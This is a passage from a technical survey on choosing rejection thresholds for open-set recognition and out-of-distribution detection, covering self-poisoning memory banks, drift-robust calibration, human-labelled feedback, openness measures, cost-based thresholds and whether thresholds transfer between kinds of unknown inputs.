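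Let ρ be the fraction of the bank's entries that are wrong, meaning that they are known inputs. Balachandran found that the fraction of new entries that were wrong was roughly a + bρ, with a about 0.05 and b about 0.945. The bank settles where the two fractions are equal, at ρ = a/(1 − b), or about 91%, even if only 5% of its entries were wrong at the start. Balachandran attributes the steep slope b mainly to the rule of admitting a fixed fraction.

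The experiments covered 96 combinations of network, known data and unknown data, drawn from images, text and documents. Unknowns made up 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of the stream and arrived at random or in bursts. The target false rejection rate was 10%. When at most 10% of inputs were unknown and they came in bursts, known inputs made up more than 90% of the bank, and AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than for the same detector without updates. In a repeat with new random seeds, it was 0.114 lower. The system often almost stopped rejecting inputs, so its false rejection rate fell towards zero.

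To prevent the loop, Balachandran compares each candidate with a fixed reserve of known examples, never with the bank itself. In the main setting, an input could enter the bank only if its conformal p-value was about 0.6% or lower. Known inputs then made up at most 11.1% of the bank in any of 4,800 runs, and the mean false rejection rate was 5.6%. But the system still caught more unknowns when it ignored the bank and used only the original score, so these tests give no reason to keep a bank.

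### When known inputs drift

A fixed threshold avoids self-poisoning but may become outdated. In the same experiments, a threshold set on training data to reject 10% of known inputs rejected 19.4% of known inputs in the test. Balachandran attributes this to drift, a change in the known inputs over time. Some of the gap may instead come from the bias in training scores described earlier, since part of the scoring was fitted to the training data.

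Balachandran's remedy, certified decontaminated calibration (CDC), uses recent unlabelled inputs to set the threshold. If a share π of inputs comes from unknown classes and the system rejects a share β of all inputs, the false rejection rate cannot exceed β/(1 − π), even if every rejected input is known. With 5% unknowns and a 10% limit on the false rejection rate, the system can therefore reject the lowest-scoring 9.5% of inputs.

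CDC estimates the share of unknowns from conformal p-values calculated with the old known data. If all inputs belonged to known classes and nothing had changed, about half of the p-values would exceed 0.5. If only 1,900 of 4,000 do, the estimated share is 1 − 1,900/2,000 = 5%. CDC then adds margins for chance variation. At a 5% error probability, these margins raise the estimated share to about 9.3%, and the system rejects only 6.9% of the stream.

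Drift that lowers the scores of known classes also lowers their p-values, which raises the estimated share of unknowns and makes the threshold more cautious. The guarantee can fail if many unknowns have p-values above 0.5 and the drift is too small to compensate. A developer can avoid this risk by assuming a maximum share of unknowns instead of estimating the share.

In 1,695 runs with substantial drift and at most 10% unknowns, CDC's false rejection rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%. In the median run, CDC caught 67% as many unknowns as a threshold chosen using labelled, up-to-date known inputs.

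Some loss is unavoidable without labels. Suppose a threshold used to reject 10% of known inputs, and 14.5% of recent inputs now fall below it. These may all be known inputs whose scores have drifted. Or known inputs may be unchanged, and 5% of the stream may be unknowns that score exactly like the lowest tenth of known inputs (0.95 × 10% + 5% = 14.5%). The unlabelled scores are identical in both cases. To keep the false rejection rate at 10% in the first case, the system can reject only 10/14.5, or 69%, of this group, so it would catch only 69% of the unknowns in the second case. Real unknowns are usually easier to separate from known inputs than these, so a better method might still improve on CDC.

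### Asking people for labels

Human labels can show whether low-scoring inputs belong to unknown classes or to known classes whose inputs have drifted. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) describes a system for uses such as medical scans, where an expert examines every rejected input anyway. The expert also labels a random sample of accepted inputs, 20% in the experiments, because unknowns among them would otherwise go unnoticed.

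Each unknown found in that sample counts five times, to account for the unknowns that nobody checked. If the expert has found 960 unknowns among rejected inputs and eight in the sample of accepted ones, the estimated false acceptance rate is 40/1,000, or 4%. The system starts by rejecting everything and lowers the threshold only when the estimated rate plus a safety margin does not exceed the limit, such as 5%. The margin has to hold at every moment and for every candidate threshold, because the system checks the estimate repeatedly and picks the threshold that looks best.

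Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the false acceptance rate then stays within the limit as long as the kind of unknown doesn't change. Changes in the known inputs or the share of unknowns don't affect this guarantee.

The expert must label everything for longer when a smaller share of inputs is unknown. On artificial data, the system first lowered its threshold after 1,770 inputs when 20% were unknown and after 14,167 when 2.5% were, or about 354 unknowns in both cases. These runs used a margin tuned by simulation, which was smaller than the proved one. With 1,000 candidate thresholds and a 20% chance of failure, the proved margin would require about 17,000 unknowns.

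The expert also keeps labelling rejected inputs after that. If a fifth of inputs are unknown and the system rejects 95% of them and 30% of known inputs, the expert labels about 43% of all inputs.

When the unknowns change, old labels become misleading. In one test, the unknowns were digits, house numbers and textures for the first 50,000 inputs, then photographs that were more like the known inputs. The false acceptance rate rose above 5% and stayed there until the system had collected enough new labels. Using only the most recent unknowns shortens this period, but a smaller sample needs a wider margin, so the threshold stays higher and the system rejects more known inputs. The system can also go back to rejecting everything as soon as it detects a change.

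*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) uses the labels to retrain the score as well as to move the threshold. In tests with CIFAR-10 as the known classes and unknowns that did not change over time, the false acceptance rate stayed below 5%. When both systems started from the same logit-based score, the retrained one eventually accepted over 40% more known inputs than the one that adjusted only its threshold. The proof covers a more cautious version, which evaluates each new score only on unknowns labelled after that score was trained. The experiments instead reused old labels, and they again used a tuned margin.

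Retraining also made the system more vulnerable to a change in the unknowns. When they switched from photographs of places to the classes of CIFAR-100, the false acceptance rate at first rose further above the limit than it did with a fixed score, because the new score had been fitted to the old unknowns. The rate then fell back below 5%, and the retrained system again accepted more known inputs than the one with a fixed score.

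## How should the threshold change with the number and share of unknown classes?

The best threshold depends on what share of the inputs come from unknown classes and how closely those classes resemble known ones. The number of unknown classes matters only if it changes one of these. Researchers often describe an open-set test by its openness, a measure of how many of its classes were missing from training, but a more open test does not necessarily need a stricter threshold.

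### What openness measures

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, define

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes)).

Target classes are those the system should recognise, usually all the training classes. Testing classes include both known and unknown classes. Suppose a system trains on ten animals and should recognise all ten. If there are 20 animals in testing, openness is 1 − √(20/30) = 0.18. If there are 100, it is 1 − √(20/110) = 0.57. Without the square root, which makes openness grow more gradually, the values would be 0.33 and 0.82. Scheirer and colleagues add that in almost any unconstrained real-world problem, the number of testing classes can grow until openness approaches 1.

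The formula doesn't account for how many inputs come from each class or how similar the unknown classes are to the known ones. Suppose the test with 20 animals has 1,000 photographs of the ten known ones. Adding ten photographs of the unknown animals would make the share of unknowns about 1%, and adding 9,000 would make it 90%, but the openness would be 0.18 in both cases. It would also be 0.18 if the ten unknown classes were household objects instead of animals.

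Openness also depends on how finely people divide the unknowns into classes. If a classifier trained on ten classes of mammals also receives photographs of birds, openness is 0.02 when all the birds count as one class and 0.47 when they count as 50 species, although the photographs are the same.

Geng and colleagues point out that the openness formula can give a negative value. A system that trains on 10 classes, needs to recognise only 3 of them and meets 15 in testing has an openness of −0.05. They replace the number of target classes in the formula with the number of training classes, which raises the result to 0.11.

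Cardoso and colleagues propose a different measure, class coverage:

coverage = √((target classes + training classes) / (2 × existing classes)),

where the existing classes are all those that the system might meet. Coverage always lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.71 for the test with 20 animals and 0.32 for the one with 100. Cardoso and colleagues argue that a system with more target classes should need rejection less, because its training data describe more of the domain. In the original formula, more target classes increase openness. Both alternatives still count only classes, so they also leave out the share of unknowns and their resemblance to known classes.

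### The share of unknowns and the cost of errors

The threshold with the lowest expected cost depends on the share of unknowns π, the cost c of rejecting a known input and the cost d of accepting an unknown one. If accepted known inputs always get the right label, the expected cost per input is

(1 − π) · c · (false rejection rate) + π · d · (false acceptance rate).

Raising the threshold slightly rejects a few more inputs of both kinds. This lowers the total cost as long as the saving on unknowns exceeds the extra cost on known inputs. The two balance at the best threshold t, where

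(1 − π) · c · f_known(t) = π · d · f_unknown(t).

Here f_known(t) and f_unknown(t) are the densities of known and unknown scores at t. In the earlier example with normal distributions, known scores have mean 3, unknown scores have mean m, and both have standard deviation 1. Solving the equation gives

t = (3 + m)/2 + ln[πd / ((1 − π)c)] / (3 − m).

The table shows the results for far unknowns (m = 0) and near ones (m = 2) when the two errors cost the same.

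| Share of unknowns | Best threshold, far | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Best threshold, near | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.77 | 1.3% | 22% | 0.30 | 0.3% | 96% |
| 50% | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 2.50 | 31% | 31% |
| 90% | 2.23 | 22% | 1.3% | 4.70 | 96% | 0.3% |

The share of unknowns has a much larger effect when they are near the known classes. Accepting nearly everything minimizes expected loss if near unknowns make up 10% of inputs, because catching them would mean rejecting too many known inputs, but at 90% it is better to reject nearly everything. The best threshold is lower for near unknowns than for far ones when the share is below about 18%, but higher when known and unknown inputs are equally common.

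A change in error costs can cancel a change in the share of unknown inputs. If 10% of inputs are unknown and accepting one costs nine times as much as rejecting a known input, the best threshold for far unknowns is 1.5, the same as with equal shares and equal costs. Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2023), in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, give examples of how costs differ. If a person has to check every accepted input, false acceptances create extra work. In an automated system with low security needs, correct labels for known inputs may matter more.

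As the share of inputs from unknown classes rises, so does the proportion of accepted inputs that are unknown, even though a fixed threshold's two error rates stay the same. A threshold of 1.355 rejects 5% of known inputs and accepts about 9% of far unknowns. About 1% of accepted inputs are then unknown if far unknowns make up 10% of all inputs, and about 45% if they make up 90%. For near unknowns, the figures are 8% and 88%.

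This makes a falling F-measure (F1 score) hard to interpret. If we treat all known classes as one, the F-measure for far unknowns at this threshold is 0.97 when 10% of inputs are unknown and 0.69 when 90% are, even though neither error rate has changed. So when a graph shows the F-measure falling as openness rises, the only cause may be that the test contains more unknown inputs.

### More unknown classes at the same share

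Suppose half of all inputs come from unknown classes, and one in ten of these classes is near while the rest are far. At the threshold of 1.355, the system accepts 74% of inputs from a near class and 9% from a far one. If there is one unknown class, the false acceptance rate is either 74% or 9%. If there are 50 with equal numbers of inputs, the rate is usually between 10% and 21%, with an average of 15%.

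The average false acceptance rate is 15% in both cases, so a larger number of unknown classes is no reason to raise the threshold if the goal is to limit the average. Having more unknown classes makes the overall rate more predictable, but it also makes it almost certain that at least one of them is close to a known class. A developer who wants to limit the false acceptance rate for every unknown class therefore needs a stricter threshold as the number of classes grows.

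### Thresholds set from openness

The W-SVM and the PI-SVM, two of the tail models described earlier, set the probability threshold to half the openness. In the PI-SVM paper, Jain and colleagues start from Chow's result that the best threshold depends on the costs of the possible decisions and on how common known and unknown inputs are. They say these numbers would come from knowledge of the application. For their experiments, they assume all classes are equally common, set the threshold to the probability of meeting an unknown, and use half the openness as that probability.

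This is a rule of thumb, since half the openness value need not equal the share of unknowns. In the same paper, Jain and colleagues say that Chow's proof does not hold for open-set recognition. In their test with 15 known letters, the rule raises the threshold from 0 to about 0.07 as the number of unknown letters grows from 0 to 11. With all 11 included, the share of unknowns would be 42% if all 26 letters were equally common.

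The table applies half the openness to the normal example with far unknowns, ten known classes and equal costs. It assumes every class is equally common.

| Unknown classes | Openness | Share assumed by the rule | Actual share | Threshold for the assumed share | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 9% | 50% | 0.74 | 1.50 |
| 90 | 0.57 | 29% | 90% | 1.20 | 2.23 |

With 90 unknown classes, the threshold of 1.20 leads to errors on about 11% of inputs, compared with 3.4% for the best threshold. Assuming a share of 50% would have given a threshold of 1.50 and reduced errors to 6.7%. Under the rule, the assumed share can never exceed 50%, because openness cannot exceed 1.

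*C2AE* also uses half the openness, but as the value of π in its formula for the threshold on reconstruction error. Its face test used between 18 and 5,705 unknown people, for an openness of up to 93%. Setting π from the openness gave only a marginally better F-measure than fixing π at 0.5, and the two scores were similar at high openness.

The normal example suggests one reason why a fixed value of 0.5 can work well. A threshold of 1.50 gives far unknowns and known inputs the same error rate, 6.7%, so the total error rate is also 6.7% whatever share of the inputs are far unknowns. A developer can therefore choose this threshold without knowing the share, but still needs to know how unknowns score.

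A more basic objection is that developers cannot observe openness. Calculating it requires the number of classes that will appear in use, including those nobody has thought of. Researchers know this number in a benchmark because they chose the unknown classes, so a threshold based on openness relies on test information that a deployed system would not have. Cardoso and colleagues object that class probabilities are also generally unknown in open-set problems, which rules out applying Bayes' theorem directly.

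The share of inputs that belong to unknown classes is easier to estimate than the number of unknown classes. Developers can sometimes infer the share from unlabelled inputs or, if the same process produces known and unknown classes, from the number of classes seen only once. A species that appears once in a million photographs hardly affects the share, but the openness formula gives it as much weight as the most common species.

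### More known classes

The number of known classes can affect the threshold even if the unknowns stay the same, because a system that tests each input against every class gives an unknown more chances to be accepted. If an unknown passes each test independently with probability 0.001, the chance that at least one of K classes accepts it is

1 − 0.999ᴷ.

If each known class has its own test, and each test independently accepts an unknown with a probability of 0.001, the chance that at least one test accepts it is 1% for 10 classes and 63% for 1,000. Keeping that chance at 1% with 1,000 classes would require each test to accept unknowns with a probability of only about 0.00001.

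Such strict tests also reject more known inputs. Suppose an unknown input's score for each class has mean 0, a known input's score for its own class has mean 5, and both follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1. Going from 10 to 1,000 classes then raises the threshold for each class from 3.09 to 4.26, and the share of known inputs that fail their own class's test from 3% to 23%.

Real scores are correlated, so the effect is usually smaller. A fox that passes the test for one breed of dog will probably pass the tests for similar breeds. If the 1,000 classes formed 100 groups and the tests within each group always agreed, the chance of accepting an unknown would be about 10% instead of 63%. Additional known classes can also tighten the boundaries of existing ones during training, as Saito and Saenko found with OVANet. The net effect of adding classes depends on the classifier,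 so developers should set the threshold again when they add them.

### What happens when tests vary the openness?

Many experiments that vary openness also vary something else. In the PI-SVM tests, the threshold changed with the openness. In the *C2AE* face test, the people with the most photographs were added to the unknowns first, and many of those added later had only one photograph, so the number of unknown classes grew much faster than their share of the inputs.

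The face test also included two simple cut-offs that did not depend on openness. One rejected images whose largest softmax probability was below 0.5, and it gave the weakest results. The other rejected images whose reconstruction error was more than 95% of the largest error in training. It was used with the network trained only on correct labels, whose performance fell rapidly as openness increased. DOC did better than the W-SVM until openness exceeded about 50%, then did worse. Because these results are F-measures, at least some of the decline is due to the growing share of unknowns.

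The results of Moon and colleagues, described earlier, come closer to isolating the effect on the threshold, because their threshold depends only on the number of known classes. In their two tests with four known classes, increasing the number of unknown classes from 10 to 50 raised openness from 0.33 to 0.63, but the threshold chosen in advance still gave a macro-F1 within 0.004 of the best.

In the newsgroup tests by Shu and colleagues, DOC's stricter thresholds helped most at an openness of 0.37 and made results slightly worse at 0.07. This fits the cost formula, in which a higher share of unknowns justifies more false rejections. However, the training classes also changed between tests, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the share of unknowns.

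### The same openness with different unknowns

How closely the unknown classes resemble the known ones can matter much more than openness. *C2AE* lists the AUROC of the largest softmax probability on six common tests. AUROC does not depend on the share of unknowns, so that share cannot explain why the results differ between tests.

| Images | Known classes | Unknown classes | Openness | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
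| Handwritten digits | 6 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.978 |
| House numbers | 6 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.886 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.677 |
| CIFAR-10, with unknowns from CIFAR-100 | 4 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.816 |
| CIFAR-10, with unknowns from CIFAR-100 | 4 | 50 | 0.63 | 0.805 |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 180 | 0.57 | 0.577 |

The first three tests have the same openness, but their AUROCs differ by up to 0.301. Increasing the number of unknown classes from 10 to 50 in the CIFAR-100 tests lowered AUROC by only 0.011. The test with 50 unknown classes had almost five times the openness of the test with four unknown classes from CIFAR-10, but it was easier.

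Cardoso and colleagues kept both the number of classes and the share of unknowns nearly constant. They used readings from phones worn at the waist to recognise six activities, leaving a different one out of training each time, so every test had five known classes and one unknown, with an openness of 0.05. The unknown activity made up between 13.6% and 18.8% of the data.

The table compares the two kinds of threshold described earlier. The first is the 10% quantile of each class's own scores. The second also uses the other known classes and is set here to favour accepting known inputs.

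| Activity left out | False acceptance rate, 10% quantile | False acceptance rate, other classes used |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 88.9% | 99.6% |
| Walking upstairs | 52.1% | 84.7% |
| Walking downstairs | 32.8% | 59.4% |
| Sitting | 72.1% | 97.0% |
| Standing | 82.7% | 90.6% |
| Lying down | 0.1% | 93.8% |

With the quantile rule, the false acceptance rate ranged from 0.1% to 88.9%, depending on which activity was unknown. Cardoso and colleagues say the rate was low for lying down because it is the activity least like the others. The second rule accepted 93.8% of the lying-down inputs, so even an unusual class can be accepted if the thresholds are lax enough. With the quantile rule, 29% of the rejected inputs came from known activities when lying down was the unknown activity, and 82% did when walking was.

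Palechor and colleagues use WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to vary how closely the unknown classes resemble the known ones. Their three tests, called protocols, divide the classes of ImageNet as shown below. The openness and share are calculated from the numbers of known and unknown classes and test images, excluding the extra "negative" classes that some of the classifiers saw in training.

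| Protocol | Known classes | Unknown classes | Openness | Share of unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 116 kinds of dog | 166 non-animal classes | 0.24 | 59% |
| P2 | 30 kinds of hunting dog | 55 other four-legged animals | 0.28 | 65% |
| P3 | 151 animals, plants and objects | 164 classes from the same broad groups | 0.19 | 52% |

Palechor and colleagues designed P3 to make unknowns the hardest to reject, yet it has the lowest openness and the smallest share of unknowns. Unknowns are easiest to reject in P1, but ordinary classification is hard there because the known dogs look alike. A threshold based on openness would be most lenient on P3, where unknowns most resemble known classes.

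One network trained only on known classes, and two others also trained on negative classes. One of these two learned to give all known classes equal probability for negative images. On P1, this training almost completely removed high softmax probabilities for unknowns. On P2 and especially P3, all three networks gave many unknowns very high probabilities, so even a strict threshold would accept them.

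*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to combinations of three training methods with five scoring methods, including the largest logit, OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine. Training the classifier to assign equal probabilities to the known classes on negative images improved almost all the scoring methods. Most combinations still performed poorly on unknown classes absent from training, particularly in the harder protocols.

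## Does a threshold chosen on one kind of unknown work on another?

Whether the threshold works depends mainly on which kind of unknown is harder to reject, since choosing it on harder unknowns makes it stricter. Most published results don't show how much this matters, because the usual benchmarks don't require researchers to fix a threshold before they see the test unknowns.

### What benchmark figures leave out

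AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can't show how well a classifier performs at the one a developer would choose. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, the AUROCs for far and near unknowns don't show that the best threshold for the far ones has an average error almost six times as high on the near ones. OpenAUC, a variant that also requires the known input to get the right label, has the same limitation.

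Other measures do use a threshold, but a new one for each set of test unknowns. Some papers, for example, report the lowest error that any threshold achieves on the test data. FPR95, as defined earlier, avoids this problem because its threshold depends only on known inputs. But papers that count unknowns as positives often use "FPR95" to mean the false rejection rate at the threshold that rejects 95% of the test unknowns.

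*Open Horizons* (Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues, 2025) uses this second version. It treats six classes of CIFAR-10 as known and the other four as unknown, and compares several scores based on features from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.877, and a score that combines all the logits had 0.875. At the thresholds that rejected 95% of the unknown images, the Mahalanobis distance also rejected 51.8% of the known images, while the logit score rejected 37.6%. So two scores with almost the same AUROC can differ greatly at a particular threshold. A developer could not have set either threshold without images from the four unknown classes.

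The open-set classification rate curve has a similar problem. It plots the share of known inputs accepted and labeled correctly against the false acceptance rate. In the first table of photographs, a threshold of 0.75 accepts one of the five unknowns and four of the five known animals, so the curve passes through 80% at a false acceptance rate of 20%. Finding that threshold requires the scores of the fox and the wolf. Cruz and colleagues therefore doubt that a threshold chosen from this curve would suit classes missing from the test.

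### Measuring the gap between scores

In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023), Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund object that tests treat each set of unknowns as a separate problem, while a deployed system needs one threshold for all of them. They also argue that AUROC ignores how far apart the scores of known and unknown inputs are. Suppose one detector gives every known input a score of 0.95 and every unknown 0.05, while another gives them 0.52 and 0.48. Both have an AUROC of 1, but the first works with any threshold between 0.05 and 0.95, while the second needs one between 0.48 and 0.52.

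Their proposed measure, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), captures this difference. It requires scores between 0 and 1. As the threshold moves from 0 to 1, one curve shows the false rejection rate and another shows the false acceptance rate. AUTC is the average of the areas under the two curves, so lower is better. The area under the first curve equals one minus the mean known score, and the area under the second equals the mean unknown score. This gives

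AUTC = ½ · (1 − mean known score + mean unknown score).

The first detector has an AUTC of 0.05 and the second 0.48.

Because AUTC depends only on the two means, it can favour a detector that makes more errors. Suppose a third detector gives 90% of known inputs a score of 1 and the rest 0, and gives 90% of unknowns a score of 0 and the rest 1. Its AUTC is 0.10, much better than 0.48. But it rejects 10% of known inputs and accepts 10% of unknowns at every threshold between 0 and 1, while the second detector makes no errors at a threshold of 0.5.

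A developer can also improve AUTC without changing any decision. Stretching the second detector's scores so that 0.52 becomes 0.95 and 0.48 becomes 0.05 lowers its AUTC to 0.05. If the stretching keeps all scores in the same order, every old threshold has a matching new one that accepts exactly the same inputs, including unknowns nobody has seen yet, so a threshold transfers no better than before. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to such transformations and leave open whether a wider gap makes detection more robust in use.

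### One threshold for three sets of unknowns

Their more useful recommendation is to fix one threshold, using either known data or a separate set of unknowns, and apply it to every test set. They tested this on two detectors, with CIFAR-10 as the known classes. ODIN uses a modified softmax probability, and SNGP uses a network designed to preserve distances between inputs. They used CIFAR-100 as the stand-in unknowns and set the threshold where the false rejection rate on CIFAR-10 equalled the false acceptance rate on CIFAR-100. At that threshold, ODIN rejected 19.6% of known images and SNGP rejected 16.2%.

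The table compares this threshold with two others. One rejects 5% of known images, and the other uses the test unknowns to make the two error rates equal.

| Detector | Test unknowns | Both error rates, threshold set on the test unknowns | False acceptance rate, 5% of known images rejected | False acceptance rate, threshold set on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | TinyImageNet | 4.7% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
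| ODIN | LSUN (scenes) | – | 11.4% | 1.9% |
| ODIN | House numbers | 18.5% | 50.9% | 17.0% |
| SNGP | TinyImageNet | 8.4% | 14.1% | 3.2% |
| SNGP | LSUN (scenes) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| SNGP | House numbers | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.8% |

(The paper gives 4.4% for the missing entry. This can't be right, because a threshold that rejects only 4.4% of known images must accept at least as many unknowns as one that rejects 5%.)

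The threshold set on CIFAR-100 accepted a smaller share of every new set than of CIFAR-100 itself. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues chose CIFAR-100 because its images look more like CIFAR-10 than those of the other sets do, so the threshold was set on hard stand-ins and tested on easier unknowns. It therefore rejected more known images than necessary. With house numbers as the unknowns, a looser threshold could have kept both of SNGP's error rates at 5%, but the CIFAR-100 threshold rejected 16.2% of known images to reduce a false acceptance rate that was already low.

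Transferring a threshold from house numbers to CIFAR-100 would have been less safe. With SNGP, a threshold set on house numbers would accept only 5% of them and reject about 5% of known images. It would be more lenient than the CIFAR-100 threshold, so it would accept more than 16.2% of the CIFAR-100 images.

The results also allow a small test of whether AUTC indicates how well a threshold transfers. Moving from the 5% threshold to the CIFAR-100 threshold lowered the false acceptance rate by between 3.8 and 33.9 percentage points across the six rows. In all six, the drop was larger where AUROC was lower. AUTC predicted the drop less well. ODIN on TinyImageNet had a worse AUTC than SNGP on the same images, 0.34 against 0.26, but its false acceptance rate fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 for SNGP. Six rows are too few to settle the question, but they give no reason to prefer AUTC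 to AUROC.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives some reason to expect a threshold to transfer between different kinds of far unknowns. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the scores of different kinds of unusual input overlapped heavily with each other but were mostly separate from those of known images. The kinds also fell in a similar order under different detectors, with slightly altered CIFAR images scoring closest to known images and butterflies and handwritten digits scoring further away. (An open-set classifier should accept the altered images, since their classes are known.) The order can still differ between detectors. In the table above, house numbers were the hardest unknowns for ODIN but among the easiest for SNGP, so a developer can't always use one detector to decide which stand-ins are hard for another.

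### OD-test

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, tested transfer on a larger scale. Their procedure, OD-test, uses three datasets at a time:

1. Train the system on the known dataset.
2. Use a second dataset as stand-in unknowns to choose the threshold and any other settings.
3. Measure accuracy on new known images and on a third dataset that the system has never seen.

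Half of the test images are known, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The datasets included handwritten digits, fashion items, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes), and random noise also served as an unknown. The researchers tested each method on all 308 compatible combinations of three datasets. For comparison, they also ran the usual test with two datasets, where the stand-ins and the test unknowns come from the same source.

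One method trained an ordinary two-class network to separate the known dataset from the stand-ins. The network was almost perfect on the datasets it had trained on, but its accuracy averaged only 68% when the unknowns came from a third dataset. If it still recognised nearly all the known images, it must have accepted about 64% of the new unknowns as known. It had learned what distinguished the two training datasets, which often didn't help it detect unknowns from another dataset.

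Methods with fewer adjustable settings lost less accuracy, but none was reliable on realistic images. ODIN did best on the larger and more varied photographs, but its average accuracy there was below 80%. Accuracy in this setting generally ranged from 60% to 78%. Results were much better on simpler images. A threshold on reconstruction error was nearly perfect when handwritten digits were the known data, and comparing an image's pixels with its nearest training images also worked well. Both methods did far worse on complex photographs.

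Shafaei and colleagues also found that three of the scores, including the largest softmax probability and ODIN, detected unknowns better with their VGG networks than with their ResNet networks, even though the ResNet networks were better at classifying images.

Reconstruction error posed a further difficulty because unknown images sometimes had unusually low errors as well as unusually high ones. The low errors probably occurred because plain images are easy to reconstruct. A single cut-off would accept these images wherever it was set. Shafaei and colleagues therefore rejected images whose error was too far from a central value in either direction, which improved accuracy but required two numbers instead of one.

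The 308 combinations don't show how much accuracy each method lost to a badly placed threshold, because a low result can also mean that the scores overlapped too much for any threshold to work. The networks are also old, so the figures are a poor guide to how accurate a modern detector would be. The procedure is still useful because a developer with several sets of stand-ins can set the threshold on each in turn and test it on the others. This gives a range of false acceptance rates instead of a single optimistic one.

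*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) finds the same weakness in newer detectors that read a trained network's internal layers. Some of them use known images and one dataset of unknowns to learn how much weight to give each layer, and researchers then check the weights on other images from the same dataset. This check would catch a detector that had memorised individual images, but not one that had learned to recognise the dataset, because the images used for learning and checking share the features that identify it. Tests on a dataset that had not been used to learn the weights showed that most of the reported gain came from recognising the dataset.

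The paper makes an exception for methods that choose only one number. A single number does leave little room for overfitting, so with thousands of stand-ins, the threshold is unlikely to depend on chance features of a few images. But it may still be in the wrong place if the stand-ins differ from the real unknowns. In the normal example, even unlimited far stand-ins would give a threshold that accepts most near unknowns.

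### Operational Open-Set Accuracy

Cruz and colleagues built this kind of transfer into a performance measure. They first define open-set accuracy at a threshold θ as

OSA(θ) = α · (share of known inputs accepted with the right label) + (1 − α) · (share of unknowns rejected),

where α is the weight on known inputs. Usually α is the share of known inputs in the data, which makes OSA the ordinary accuracy of a classifier that has "unknown" as an extra class. Suppose a test has 800 known inputs and 200 unknowns. If the system accepts and correctly labels 700 of the known inputs and rejects 150 of the unknowns, its OSA is 850/1,000, or 0.85.

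Operational Open-Set Accuracy (OOSA) is the OSA a classifier achieves with a threshold chosen on a separate validation set. The developer finds the θ with the highest OSA on known inputs and stand-ins for unknowns, then measures OSA at the same θ on new known inputs and different unknowns.

The known classes in their experiments were ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The stand-ins came from two groups of 1,000 other ImageNet categories, which Vaze and colleagues had selected by their similarity in meaning to the known classes. The categories in 21K-P Hard are more similar than those in 21K-P Easy. In the main experiment, the developer's data consisted of 10,000 images of known classes and 9,800 images from Hard. A second experiment used 50,000 images of known classes and 50,000 from Easy.

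The table gives results for the Hiera-H network, using PostMax (which divides the largest logit by the feature norm) and the largest softmax probability. The last column is the accuracy of a system that rejects every image, calculated from the number of images in each test.

| Test unknowns | PostMax, Hard stand-ins | Softmax, Hard stand-ins | PostMax, Easy stand-ins | Softmax, Easy stand-ins | Rejecting everything |
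|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.863 | 0.808 | 0.50 |
| NINCO | 0.740 | 0.739 | 0.733 | 0.730 | 0.37 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.885 | 0.810 | 0.64 |
| Places | 0.785 | 0.754 | 0.801 | 0.748 | 0.50 |
| SUN | 0.795 | 0.758 | 0.812 | 0.752 | 0.50 |
| Textures | 0.764 | 0.756 | 0.813 | 0.746 | 0.34 |
| 21K-P Easy | 0.818 | 0.740 | – | – | 0.83 |
| 21K-P Hard | – | – | 0.634 | 0.673 | 0.83 |

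With Hard stand-ins, PostMax did at least as well as softmax on every set, but a better ranking did not always lead to better decisions. On NINCO, PostMax's AUROC was 0.04 higher than softmax's, but its accuracy at the chosen threshold was only 0.001 higher.

Cruz and colleagues say that harder stand-ins generally give better performance, but the table doesn't clearly support this. PostMax did better with Easy stand-ins on five of the six sets that appear in both experiments. However, this isn't a fair test of the stand-ins, because the second experiment also exchanged the known images used to set the threshold for those used in the test.

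### From easy stand-ins to hard unknowns

The most demanding transfer, in the last row of the table, applies thresholds set on Easy to Hard. PostMax scored 0.634 and softmax 0.673. Softmax also scored higher with a second network, ConvNeXtV2-H, at 0.672 compared with 0.647 for PostMax. Yet PostMax ranked these images better, with an AUROC on Hiera-H of 0.77 compared with 0.73 for softmax.

A better score can do worse in this way because it separates the easy unknowns more clearly from known inputs, which leads to a more lenient threshold. Suppose known inputs have a mean of 3 under both of two scores, and every group has a standard deviation of 1. Easy and hard unknowns have means of 0 and 2 under score A, and 1 and 2.1 under score B. The table shows the results of setting the threshold on the easy unknowns and applying it to the hard ones.

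| Score | AUROC, easy | AUROC, hard | Threshold set on easy | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate, hard | Average error, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.76 | 1.5 | 7% | 69% | 38% |
| B | 0.92 | 0.74 | 2.0 | 16% | 54% | 35% |

Score A ranks both kinds of unknown better than score B does, but score B makes fewer errors on the hard unknowns because its threshold is stricter. Similarly, DeVries and Taylor's learned confidence did worse than softmax on one network once its threshold was chosen using stand-ins for the unknowns.

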